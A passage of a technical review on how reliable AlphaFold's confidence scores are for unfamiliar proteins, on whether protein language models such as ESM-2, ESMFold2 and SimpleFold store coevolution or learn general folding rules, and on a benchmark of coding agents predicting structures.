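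Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, found a similar correlation of 0.73 for single residues. For pTM, they found a correlation of 0.84 on 151 chains with more than 800 resolved residues and no close template covering half the chain, so a lack of solved homologs does not by itself seem to make the score unreliable. The prediction whose score was most inflated, for the PDB entry 6OFS, looks like a plausible alternative conformation rather than a plain failure.

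DeepMind's usual cut-offs for pLDDT, AlphaFold's confidence score for each residue, are 90, 70 and 50. Above 90, about 80% of side chains have roughly the right first rotation angle. Above 70, the backbone is generally correct. Below 50, Google DeepMind (2021) advises against interpreting the predicted structure except as a sign of possible disorder. In the human proteome, 36% of residues score above 90 and 58% above 70.

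pLDDT is a fairly good predictor of disorder. On a standard benchmark, a randomly chosen disordered residue has a lower score than a randomly chosen ordered one about 90% of the time. For an orphan protein, though, a low score has two possible explanations: the chain may have no fixed shape, or it may have one that AlphaFold could not find.

### What an average can hide

Suppose 1,000 proteins each receive a pLDDT of 90. Of these, 980 have familiar folds and an average lDDT of 91, and the other 20 have new folds and an average of 41. The overall average is 0.98 × 91 + 0.02 × 41 = 90, so the score is calibrated across the whole set but 49 points too high on average for the new folds. An error of this kind could go unnoticed in the 10,795 chains, because few of them are likely to have new folds.

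A high score would also mean less for unfamiliar proteins even if AlphaFold detected its errors equally well on every kind of protein. Suppose it gives a high score to 95% of correct predictions and 20% of wrong ones:

| | Familiar proteins | Unfamiliar proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions with the right fold | 95% | 30% |
| Right and high-scoring | 90.3% | 28.5% |
| Wrong and high-scoring | 1% | 14% |
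| Share of high-scoring predictions that are right | 99% | 67% |

The confidence network works the same way in both columns, and a high score is less trustworthy in the second only because more of the predictions there are wrong. These rates are invented, but the calculation applies to any group of proteins that is harder to predict than the set used to check the score.

### Predictions against experimental maps

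Most tests compare predictions with structures in the PDB, which are themselves interpretations of data. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, instead calculated electron density maps from the X-ray measurements for 102 crystal structures, without using the deposited models. They used AlphaFold predictions to start the calculations, so any bias should have favoured the predictions. But the average correlation with the maps was 0.56 for the predictions and 0.86 for the deposited models.

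Proteins can also change slightly from one crystal to another. As a control, Terwilliger and colleagues compared 926 pairs of structures of the same molecules in different crystal forms. The errors below are distances between matching α-carbons after overlaying the whole chains:

| | Median error | Errors above 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| pLDDT 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| pLDDT 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
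| pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein, two crystal forms | 0.3 Å | 5% |

pLDDT ranks the errors correctly, but one residue in ten with a score above 90 is more than 2 Å out of place. Some of these are not failures of pLDDT, because a perfectly predicted domain in the wrong position produces large errors after a whole-chain overlay. Distances between α-carbons 4–8 Å apart were typically off by only 0.1 Å, while distances of about 50 Å were off by 0.7 Å.

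Side chains give a stricter test of local accuracy. Terwilliger and colleagues moved each predicted side chain onto the experimental backbone, which removes the effect of misplaced domains. Among residues with a pLDDT above 70, 7% of side chains clearly did not fit the experimental density map, compared with 2% between experimental structures of the same protein in different crystal forms. The rate was also 7% among residues discussed in the original publications, which include many that matter for the protein's function.

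These proteins were not especially unfamiliar to AlphaFold. The team chose structures solved with SAD as a rough guide to difficulty, but 86% of the residues had a pLDDT above 90. Only 2% scored below 70, so the figures for low scores are based on little data.

### A prediction 7.7 Å from the crystal structure

The sponge *Geodia cydonium* makes a protein called SAML, which has two antibody-like domains. López-Sagaseta and Urdiciain (2025), in *Severe deviation in protein fold prediction by advanced AI*, found an r.m.s.d. of 7.7 Å between its crystal structure and AlphaFold's prediction, with some residues more than 30 Å from their true positions. According to Navarrabiomed, the Spanish institute where they work, each domain alone was accurate to within 0.9 Å. The error was in the angle between the domains, and generating a wider range of predictions did not correct it.

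The crystal could have forced the domains into an unusual arrangement, but this is less likely because the team found the same fold in two different crystal forms of RTK, a similar sponge protein. SAML's RCSB PDB entry, *Crystal structure of Geodia cydonium sponge adhesion molecule long form (SAML)*, lists a computer-predicted model as the starting point for solving the structure. That is plausible despite the 7.7 Å error, because crystallographers can place each domain separately.

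Navarrabiomed concludes that AlphaFold does not adequately model the arrangement of domains, particularly when a protein has few homologs. One protein, SAML, can't establish this in general, and Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues found that 70% of their 151 long chains had a TM-score above 0.7. SAML shows why a high pLDDT doesn't indicate that the angle between domains is correct. If the PAE between SAML's domains was high, AlphaFold's output contained a warning about the error. If it was low, AlphaFold's confidence was miscalibrated.

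### Low scores that warn and high scores that mislead

When the alignment is shallow, a low score is often a correct sign that the predicted structure is wrong. Zheng and colleagues used deeper alignments to raise the scores of some low-scoring human proteins above 70, and most of those proteins' predicted structures also changed in overall shape. If the new models are right, most of the old ones were wrong, as their low scores indicated.

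Some low scores understate a model's accuracy. *AlphaFold model quality self‐assessment improvement via deep graph learning* (Verburgt, Zhang and Kihara, 2025) describes a 208-residue helical protein whose model in the AlphaFold database is within 0.67 Å of the crystal structure, although the model's average pLDDT is only 72. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* (Williams, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys low-scoring regions in human proteins. It classes some as "near-predictive", meaning that they resemble folded protein and may be nearly correct, and others as "barbed wire", which has no predictive value. The appearance of a low-scoring region can therefore help a user decide whether to discard it.

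High scores on bad models are the more dangerous error. Verburgt and colleagues compared database models of 530 proteins with their experimental structures. Of the 3,977 residues with a true lDDT below 50, 14% had a pLDDT above 90. In human guanylate-binding protein 2, AlphaFold mispredicted a helix and a loop in the middle of the protein but gave them scores of 81 to 91.

The test set also includes structures released before AlphaFold 2's training cut-off, such as a domain of the human protein BIRC1. AlphaFold predicted a helix in the domain's disordered tail with a pLDDT of 61 to 93, but the true lDDT was about 33 to 63. The rate of overconfident errors could be higher among proteins outside the network's training data.

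Much of the evidence on new folds comes from individual proteins. *AlphaFold two years on* describes crystal structures that researchers solved with AlphaFold predictions, including those of a protein with a novel fold and a designed protein. For BCCIPα, however, AlphaFold predicted the wrong structure. Successful predictions are more likely to reach the literature, since crystallographers who fail with a prediction can use another method and may not mention it. Chakravarty and colleagues found that AlphaFold's scores for fold-switching proteins ranked wrong models above correct ones.

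Sequences altered in the laboratory are unfamiliar in another way, because their homologs provide information about the unaltered protein. George Makhatadze of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute tested AlphaFold 2, RoseTTAFold2 and two networks that use no alignment, OmegaFold and ESMFold. RPI (2026) reports that all four tools' confidence scores were too high for the accuracy of their predictions. This is consistent with the good average calibration on natural proteins, since few chains in the PDB tests were altered in ways that change their structure.

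### Checks for a protein with few relatives

The easiest check is the number of effective sequences at each position in the alignment. Below about 30, the risk of a wrong fold rises sharply, and a deeper sequence search may help. Counting by position also reveals a domain with no coverage in an otherwise deep alignment. But the count doesn't show whether the homologs point to the wrong fold, as BCCIPα's probably do. A low count can also be a false alarm, because AlphaFold still predicts many proteins with shallow alignments well.

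Comparing several predictions of the same protein can show that the answer is unstable. Verburgt and colleagues ran AlphaFold 2 five times with half of the structure module's features randomly switched off, and residues that moved more between runs tended to have a lower true lDDT. They fed this variation into a new confidence network, along with features from a protein language model and information from the pair representation. The network gave a pLDDT above 90 to 7.6% of the residues with a true lDDT below 50, about half of AlphaFold's rate.

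*Highlights of model quality assessment in CASP16* (Fadini, Adiyaman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best methods for judging models generally rely on consensus among many models, but that users rarely have many independent ones. Predictions from different seeds share the same weights, and AlphaFold 2's five versions share most of their training data, so they can all repeat the same memorized mistake. Comparing models built from different alignments is a stronger test. The method that ranked first for overall structure at CASP16 compared each candidate with five reference models built this way.

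For a protein with more than one domain, users should check the PAE between domains. The AlphaFold database shows PAE as a grid with residues along both axes, where darker green means a lower expected error. Two dark squares on the diagonal with pale areas between them mean that AlphaFold is confident about each domain but not about how they fit together. Checking PAE can therefore reveal errors that pLDDT misses. It doesn't help if AlphaFold is confident in a wrong arrangement, and a domain with the wrong fold can have a low PAE throughout.

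Finally, the user can run a network that needs no alignment, such as ESMFold, and check whether its model and AlphaFold's have a TM-score above 0.5. For the viral protein 7qrr, where only ESMFold's model was good enough to solve the crystal structure, this comparison would have revealed the conflict, though not which model to trust. Agreement between the two networks is more informative than agreement between AlphaFold runs with different seeds, because the networks use different inputs. However, both learned from natural proteins and the PDB, so they can make the same error.

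*Do AI Models for Protein Structure Prediction Get Electrostatics Right?* reports such a case, which Makhatadze found by accident. After a miscommunication, the laboratory made a version of the protein U1A with four substitutions to residues that can carry a charge. Measurements showed that it had at least twice as much helix as the original and formed groups of three, while the original stays single. AlphaFold 2, RoseTTAFold2, OmegaFold and ESMFold all predicted much the same wrong structure.

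## Predicting structure from a single sequence

ESMFold, one of the four tools that mispredicted the altered U1A, needs only one sequence. Instead of an alignment, it uses a protein language model, a network trained to fill in hidden residues across millions of proteins. Because it doesn't have to find related sequences, it might help with proteins that have few relatives. How well it works depends on whether the language model learned general rules about proteins or mostly stored the alignments of the families it trained on.

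### How a language model replaces the alignment

Developers train a protein language model to predict hidden residues, a task that was also part of AlphaFold 2's training. AlphaFold 2 had the rest of the alignment as input, but a language model receives one sequence at a time, so any information it uses about the protein's relatives has to come from its weights.

If the input is a single sequence from the toy alignment of opposite charges, with a glutamate at *j* and a hidden residue at *i*, the network can predict the hidden residue reliably only if its weights encode the link between the two positions. Training therefore favors weights that store each family's coevolution. A general rule that touching residues tend to have opposite charges would also help, but only if the network could predict which residues touch.

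The best-known model of this kind is ESM-2, which a team led by Alex Rives, then at Meta, released in 2022. *GeoEPred* reports that ESM-2 was trained on about 65 million unique sequences, sampled from about 43 million clusters. To predict a structure, researchers run the protein's sequence through the trained model and keep its internal features. The 3-billion-parameter version produces 37 sets of 2,560 features per residue, or about 14 million numbers for myoglobin. A second network, trained on known structures, turns the features into coordinates.

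Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, measured how much coevolution ESM-2's weights contain. They changed each residue of a protein to every possible amino acid and recorded how the output changed at all the other positions:

$$J_{ia,jb} = f_{jb}(x^{i\to a}) - f_{jb}(x)$$

Here $f_{jb}(x)$ is the network's score for amino acid $b$ at position $j$, before the softmax, and $x^{i\to a}$ is the sequence with amino acid $a$ at position $i$. In the toy family, changing residue *i* from arginine to glutamate should raise the score for arginine at *j*. Each pair of positions gets a 20 × 20 table of these differences, and large entries mean the two positions are strongly linked. A Potts model is a classical statistical model that fits such a table to every pair of columns in an alignment. When applied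 to a Potts model, the procedure returns exactly the fitted values.

Zhang and colleagues compared ESM-2 with a similar classical model fitted to each family's alignment. For each of 1,431 proteins, they took the strongest predicted contacts between residues far apart in the chain, one for every two residues in the protein. On average, 80% of ESM-2's predictions were real contacts, compared with 67% of the classical model's. So ESM-2, given one sequence, predicted contacts better than a simple analysis of the whole alignment. But all these proteins came from families with more than 1,000 sequences, so the result doesn't extend to orphans.

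### From RGN2 to ESMFold2

RGN2, from 2022, was an early folding network built on a language model. In *A language model beats alphafold2 on orphans*, a commentary on RGN2, Michaud, Madani and Fraser report that it improved accuracy for orphan and designed proteins. The same year, Wang introduced trRosettaX-Single, which uses language-model features to predict the geometry between pairs of residues, then builds a structure by minimizing an energy. It also outperformed AlphaFold 2 on orphans, and its average TM-score on designed proteins was 0.79.

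ESMFold, also from 2022, combined ESM-2 with a folding network much like AlphaFold 2's. It builds its initial pair representation from the language model's attention scores instead of an alignment, then refines it with triangle updates. Its accuracy came close to AlphaFold 2's on ordinary proteins but fell well behind on the harder ones from CASP14.

Biohub, a biomedical institute funded by the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, released a much larger successor on 27 May 2026. Biohub (2026) trained the language model, ESMC, on about 2.8 billion sequences, roughly 43 times the number *GeoEPred* reports for ESM-2. The largest version has 6 billion parameters in 80 layers, and Biohub's *ESMC 6B* reports that training it took 2.37 × 10²³ arithmetic operations.

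Biohub then trained a folding network, ESMFold2, on top of ESMC without changing the language model's weights. According to Tamarind Bio's *Use ESMFold2 Online*, the network combines the activations of all ESMC's layers into a pair representation. It refines this representation with triangle multiplication and no attention, repeating the process several times. A diffusion module produces the atom positions. Dropping triangle attention fits Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues' finding that Boltz-1 did as well without it.

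ESMFold2 can run with or without an alignment. On FoldBench, a benchmark of recent complexes, Tamarind Bio lists these success rates for antibodies bound to their targets:

| Network and input | Acceptable antibody complexes |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3, with alignments | 47% |
| ESMFold2, single sequences | 50% |
| ESMFold2, with alignments | 53% |

Adding the alignment raised ESMFold2's rate by only three points, but an alignment should matter least for antibodies, which don't coevolve with their targets. Biohub recommends alignments for difficult targets in its ESMFold2 model card, which suggests that alignments still contain information missing from ESMC's weights.

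Even in single-sequence mode, ESMFold2 relies partly on what it learned indirectly from alignments. Biohub trained it on PDB structures up to September 2021 and on the AlphaFold database, whose structures AlphaFold 2 had predicted using alignments.

Outside researchers were impressed but had questions about unfamiliar proteins. Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University told Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, that his biggest question is how well ESMFold2 predicts proteins very different from known ones. His team had found that the first ESMFold was not especially good at predicting unusual structures, particularly those from environmental samples. Most of the sequences in Biohub's new atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures come from such samples.

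### SimpleFold drops the pair representation

AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3, ESMFold and ESMFold2 all have a pair representation. To test whether a network needs one, Wang, Lu and colleagues at Apple (2025) built *SimpleFold*, a folding network made entirely of ordinary transformer blocks, with no alignment, pair representation or triangle updates. It takes ESM-2 features for each residue as input.

SimpleFold generates atoms by flow matching, a close relative of the diffusion in AlphaFold 3. During training, the developers mix the true positions $x$ with random noise $\varepsilon$, and the network learns the velocity that leads from the noise to the structure:

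$$x_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,\varepsilon, \qquad v = x - \varepsilon$$

Suppose an atom's true coordinate is 10 and its noise value is −2. At $t$ = 0.75 the atom is at 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 2 = 7, and its velocity is 10 − (−2) = 12. Moving at that velocity for the remaining quarter of the time brings it to 7 + 3 = 10. To predict a structure, the network starts from pure noise and takes up to 500 small steps, estimating the velocity again at each one. As with AlphaFold 3, the developers rotate the training structures at random instead of building rotation symmetry into the network.

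They trained six sizes of the network. The largest has about 3 billion parameters, and its training data included about 160,000 PDB structures released before May 2020 and nearly 9 million predicted ones. These are the average TM-scores on two standard test sets:

| | CAMEO, 183 proteins from 2022 | CASP14, 70 proteins from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, with alignments | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | 0.853 | 0.701 |
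| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | 0.837 | 0.720 |

ESMFold is a better comparison than AlphaFold 2 for judging whether SimpleFold needs a pair representation and triangle updates. ESMFold has both and uses the same language model as SimpleFold, whereas AlphaFold 2's lead on CASP14 could also come from its alignments. ESMFold and SimpleFold are about equally accurate, so a network can reach ESMFold's level on single chains without those parts. SimpleFold still compares every pair of residues when it computes attention, but it doesn't carry features for each pair from one block to the next.

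SimpleFold may still get some of its accuracy indirectly from the parts it lacks, because most of its training structures were predictions by AlphaFold 2 or ESMFold, which have those parts. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained a version with 700 million parameters on the PDB alone, and it had a TM-score of 0.606 on CASP14. Two rounds of training on its own predictions raised the score to 0.649. The same network trained on the other models' predictions scored 0.680, so most of the accuracy didn't depend on those predictions.

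One pass of the largest SimpleFold on a 256-residue protein takes about 1.4 trillion operations, compared with about 31 trillion for AlphaFold 2, but SimpleFold needs hundreds of passes. With 500 steps, it took 37 seconds for 256 residues, while AlphaFold 2's network took 8 seconds. At 1,024 residues, both took about 111 seconds. The smaller versions of SimpleFold are much faster, and none of them needs a sequence search.

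When SimpleFold fails, it usually gets the helices and strands right but arranges them wrongly. ESMFold fails in the same way on some of the same proteins, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to the ESM-2 features that both models use. If they are right, a better language model would help more than a better folding network.

SimpleFold predicts only single chains. For complexes, the evidence still favours keeping the pair representation, because Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues' network did much worse on antibodies without pair updates. Biohub kept triangle multiplication in ESMFold2, which it designed largely for complexes.

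### Orphans and designed proteins

Wang and colleagues compared SimpleFold with AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold on two test sets that RGN2's developers had assembled for single-sequence methods, one of 77 orphans and one of designed proteins. They kept only the 62 designed proteins released after 1 May 2020, the latest training cut-off among the three networks. They describe no such date filter for the orphans, so the networks may have trained on the structures of some of them.

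| Average score | AlphaFold 2 | ESMFold | SimpleFold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed: TM-score | 0.831 | 0.839 | 0.852 |
| Designed: GDT-TS | 85.0 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Designed: lDDT, all atoms | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.807 |
| Orphans: TM-score | 0.430 | 0.391 | 0.433 |
| Orphans: GDT-TS | 74.7 | 70.0 | 72.8 |
| Orphans: lDDT, all atoms | 0.618 | 0.485 | 0.651 |

All three networks predict the designed proteins well, because these proteins have regular shapes and clear sequences. SimpleFold is slightly ahead, but a language model gives no large advantage on these proteins.

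On the orphans, ESMFold scores worse than AlphaFold 2 on every measure, although AlphaFold 2 had only the query to work with. SimpleFold scores better than AlphaFold 2 on all-atom lDDT and the same on TM-score, but worse on GDT-TS, α-carbon lDDT and r.m.s.d. These results don't support the idea that language models have solved the problem. Wang and colleagues present the two sets as clear evidence that SimpleFold generalizes without an alignment. For the orphans, the table supports only the weaker conclusion that SimpleFold is about as good as AlphaFold 2 with an empty alignment.

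The orphan scores also seem to conflict, since a GDT-TS of 75 normally means a good model and a TM-score of 0.43 a doubtful one. Short chains would explain this. In a 30-residue protein, the TM-score's distance scale $d_0$ is only about 1.3 Å. If every residue is 1.9 Å out of place, GDT-TS is 75 and the TM-score is 0.30. With the same errors in a 150-residue protein, GDT-TS is still 75 but the TM-score is 0.85. If many of the 77 orphans are around 30 residues long, the averages are weak evidence of how often each network found the right fold.

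The study of *Meloidogyne* worms described earlier supports the same conclusion. AlphaFold 2, ESMFold and OmegaFold all performed poorly on the worms' orphan proteins, and disorder could not fully explain the poor results. None of these proteins has an experimental structure, so the researchers judged the predictions by their consistency with one another and with what is typical of known proteins.

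### Stored alignments or general rules

A language model doesn't need a user to find homologs, but it may have relied on them during training. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that, at every model size, ESM-2's accuracy on a protein correlates strongly with the number of similar sequences in its training set. They argue that a network that had learned the physics of folding should not depend on this number. The network could still have learned some general rules alongside the statistics of protein families.

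They found a second sign of storage in protein isoforms, different versions of a protein that a cell makes from one gene. They collected 18 isoforms that lack a piece from inside a folded domain. One is human myoglobin without its first two helices. ESMFold predicted that the rest keeps its usual shape, to within 0.81 Å, which would expose water-avoiding residues that the missing helices normally cover. Such a protein would more likely unfold or take another shape, though nobody has determined the isoforms' structures by experiment. AlphaFold 2, which uses an alignment, made the same prediction, to within 0.49 Å, so replacing the alignment with a language model didn't remove this error.

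If ESM-2 stores coevolution, it could store it for whole protein families or for smaller pieces of proteins. Zhang and colleagues tested this by hiding an entire protein except for two 11-residue segments that touch, then revealing more residues and checking when ESM-2 predicted the contact again. If the model needed to recognize the whole family, residues from anywhere in the protein should help about equally. Instead, revealing the residues next to the segments was roughly three times as effective as revealing the same number at random.

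| Distance between segment centres | Neighbours needed on each outer side to recover half of the contacts |
|---|---|
| 15 residues | about 16 |
| 50 to 100 residues | 22 |
| More than 100 residues | 30 |

The contacts often reappeared suddenly. In SusD, a bacterial protein that binds starch, two helices nearly 200 positions apart in the sequence touch. ESM-2 predicted no contact when 13 neighbouring residues were revealed on each side, but predicted the contact fully with 14. Of the segment pairs 15 residues apart that recovered, 82% made most of their recovery in a single step. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESM-2 recognizes pairs of short sequence motifs and recalls how they usually fit together. They don't rule out that it also recognizes whole folds, because a long enough stretch of revealed sequence could identify the protein.

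A rough calculation suggests that ESM-2 has enough parameters for this. There are about 20,000 known protein families. If a typical member has 256 residues, it has 32,640 pairs of positions, and each pair needs a table of 400 numbers. Storing every table for every family would take about 261 billion numbers, far more than the number of parameters in ESM-2. If each position makes only four contacts and the network stores only the tables for those, the total falls to about 4 billion, close to the 3 billion parameters at which ESM-2 stops improving much. Motifs shared by several families would reduce it further. The match is suggestive at best, because a network doesn't store one number per parameter.

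Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, argue that accurate contacts don't prove a model uses coevolution. They renamed the amino acids the same way in every sequence of a family, for example by writing every arginine as tryptophan and every glutamate as glycine. The toy alignment's two columns would still have 1 bit of mutual information after this change, and they prove that a Potts model finds the same contacts after any such renaming.

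When Batra and Keluskar renamed all twenty amino acids at random, the language model ESM-2 kept an average of only 1.5% of its original top predicted contacts across nine proteins. It kept about 66% when they swapped amino acids only within chemically similar groups. Larger versions of ESM-2 handled these within-group swaps better, but none handled the random ones.

ESM-2's failure is compatible with the network having stored alignments, because a renamed sequence matches no family in the training data and leaves it no family or motif to recall. But a network that had learned physics should fail too, because a real protein with those substitutions would not keep its fold. The failure of the MSA Transformer, a language model that reads whole alignments, is more informative. It had the same renamed alignments as the Potts model and could have calculated the coevolution from them, but it kept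 only 15% of its contacts.

Together, these tests suggest that a language model partly makes up for a lack of known relatives. It can help when relatives exist but a search can't recognize them, which may be why ESMFold succeeded with the viral protein 7qrr. It may also help with a protein that has no family but contains motifs common in other families. If the motifs are rare too, ESM-2 has learned little that applies to the protein, and the orphan scores suggest that this is often the case.

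Biohub takes the more optimistic view that ESMC has learned the rules of how proteins fold and interact. As evidence, it reports that researchers used ESMFold2 to design small proteins that bind five medically important targets, and that 36–88% of the compact designs bound in the laboratory. The designs had minimal similarity to known sequences, so the network wasn't retrieving whole proteins. It could still have combined familiar motifs in new ways, which would be enough for a designed protein but perhaps not for a natural orphan. Retraining a language model with whole protein families left out, as Ahdritz and colleagues did with folds, would be a more direct test.

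### General coding agents without databases

Testing general-purpose AI systems is another way to examine how much accuracy comes from known related proteins. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested 12 coding agents, which are language models that write and run their own programs, on proteins from CASP16. The agents, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had to produce all-atom structures within a fixed time without using other neural networks such as AlphaFold.

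The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT-TS of 56.9 when it could search sequence and structure databases. Without them, its average fell to 24.1. A predicted structure with every residue between 4 and 8 Å out of place scores 25, so most of the predictions made without databases were probably far from the right structure.

Even with the databases, the agents relied heavily on solved structures of related proteins. They came close to AlphaFold 3 on proteins with close templates, but where a template search found nothing, their average score was less than half of AlphaFold 3's. They also had trouble recognizing a good answer. The energy functions of Rosetta and a traditional physics program were barely better than chance at picking the better of an agent's two attempts. AlphaFold 2's scores ranked decoys much better than Rosetta's in Roney and Ovchinnikov's test, so an agent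 that could use AlphaFold to judge its attempts might do considerably better.
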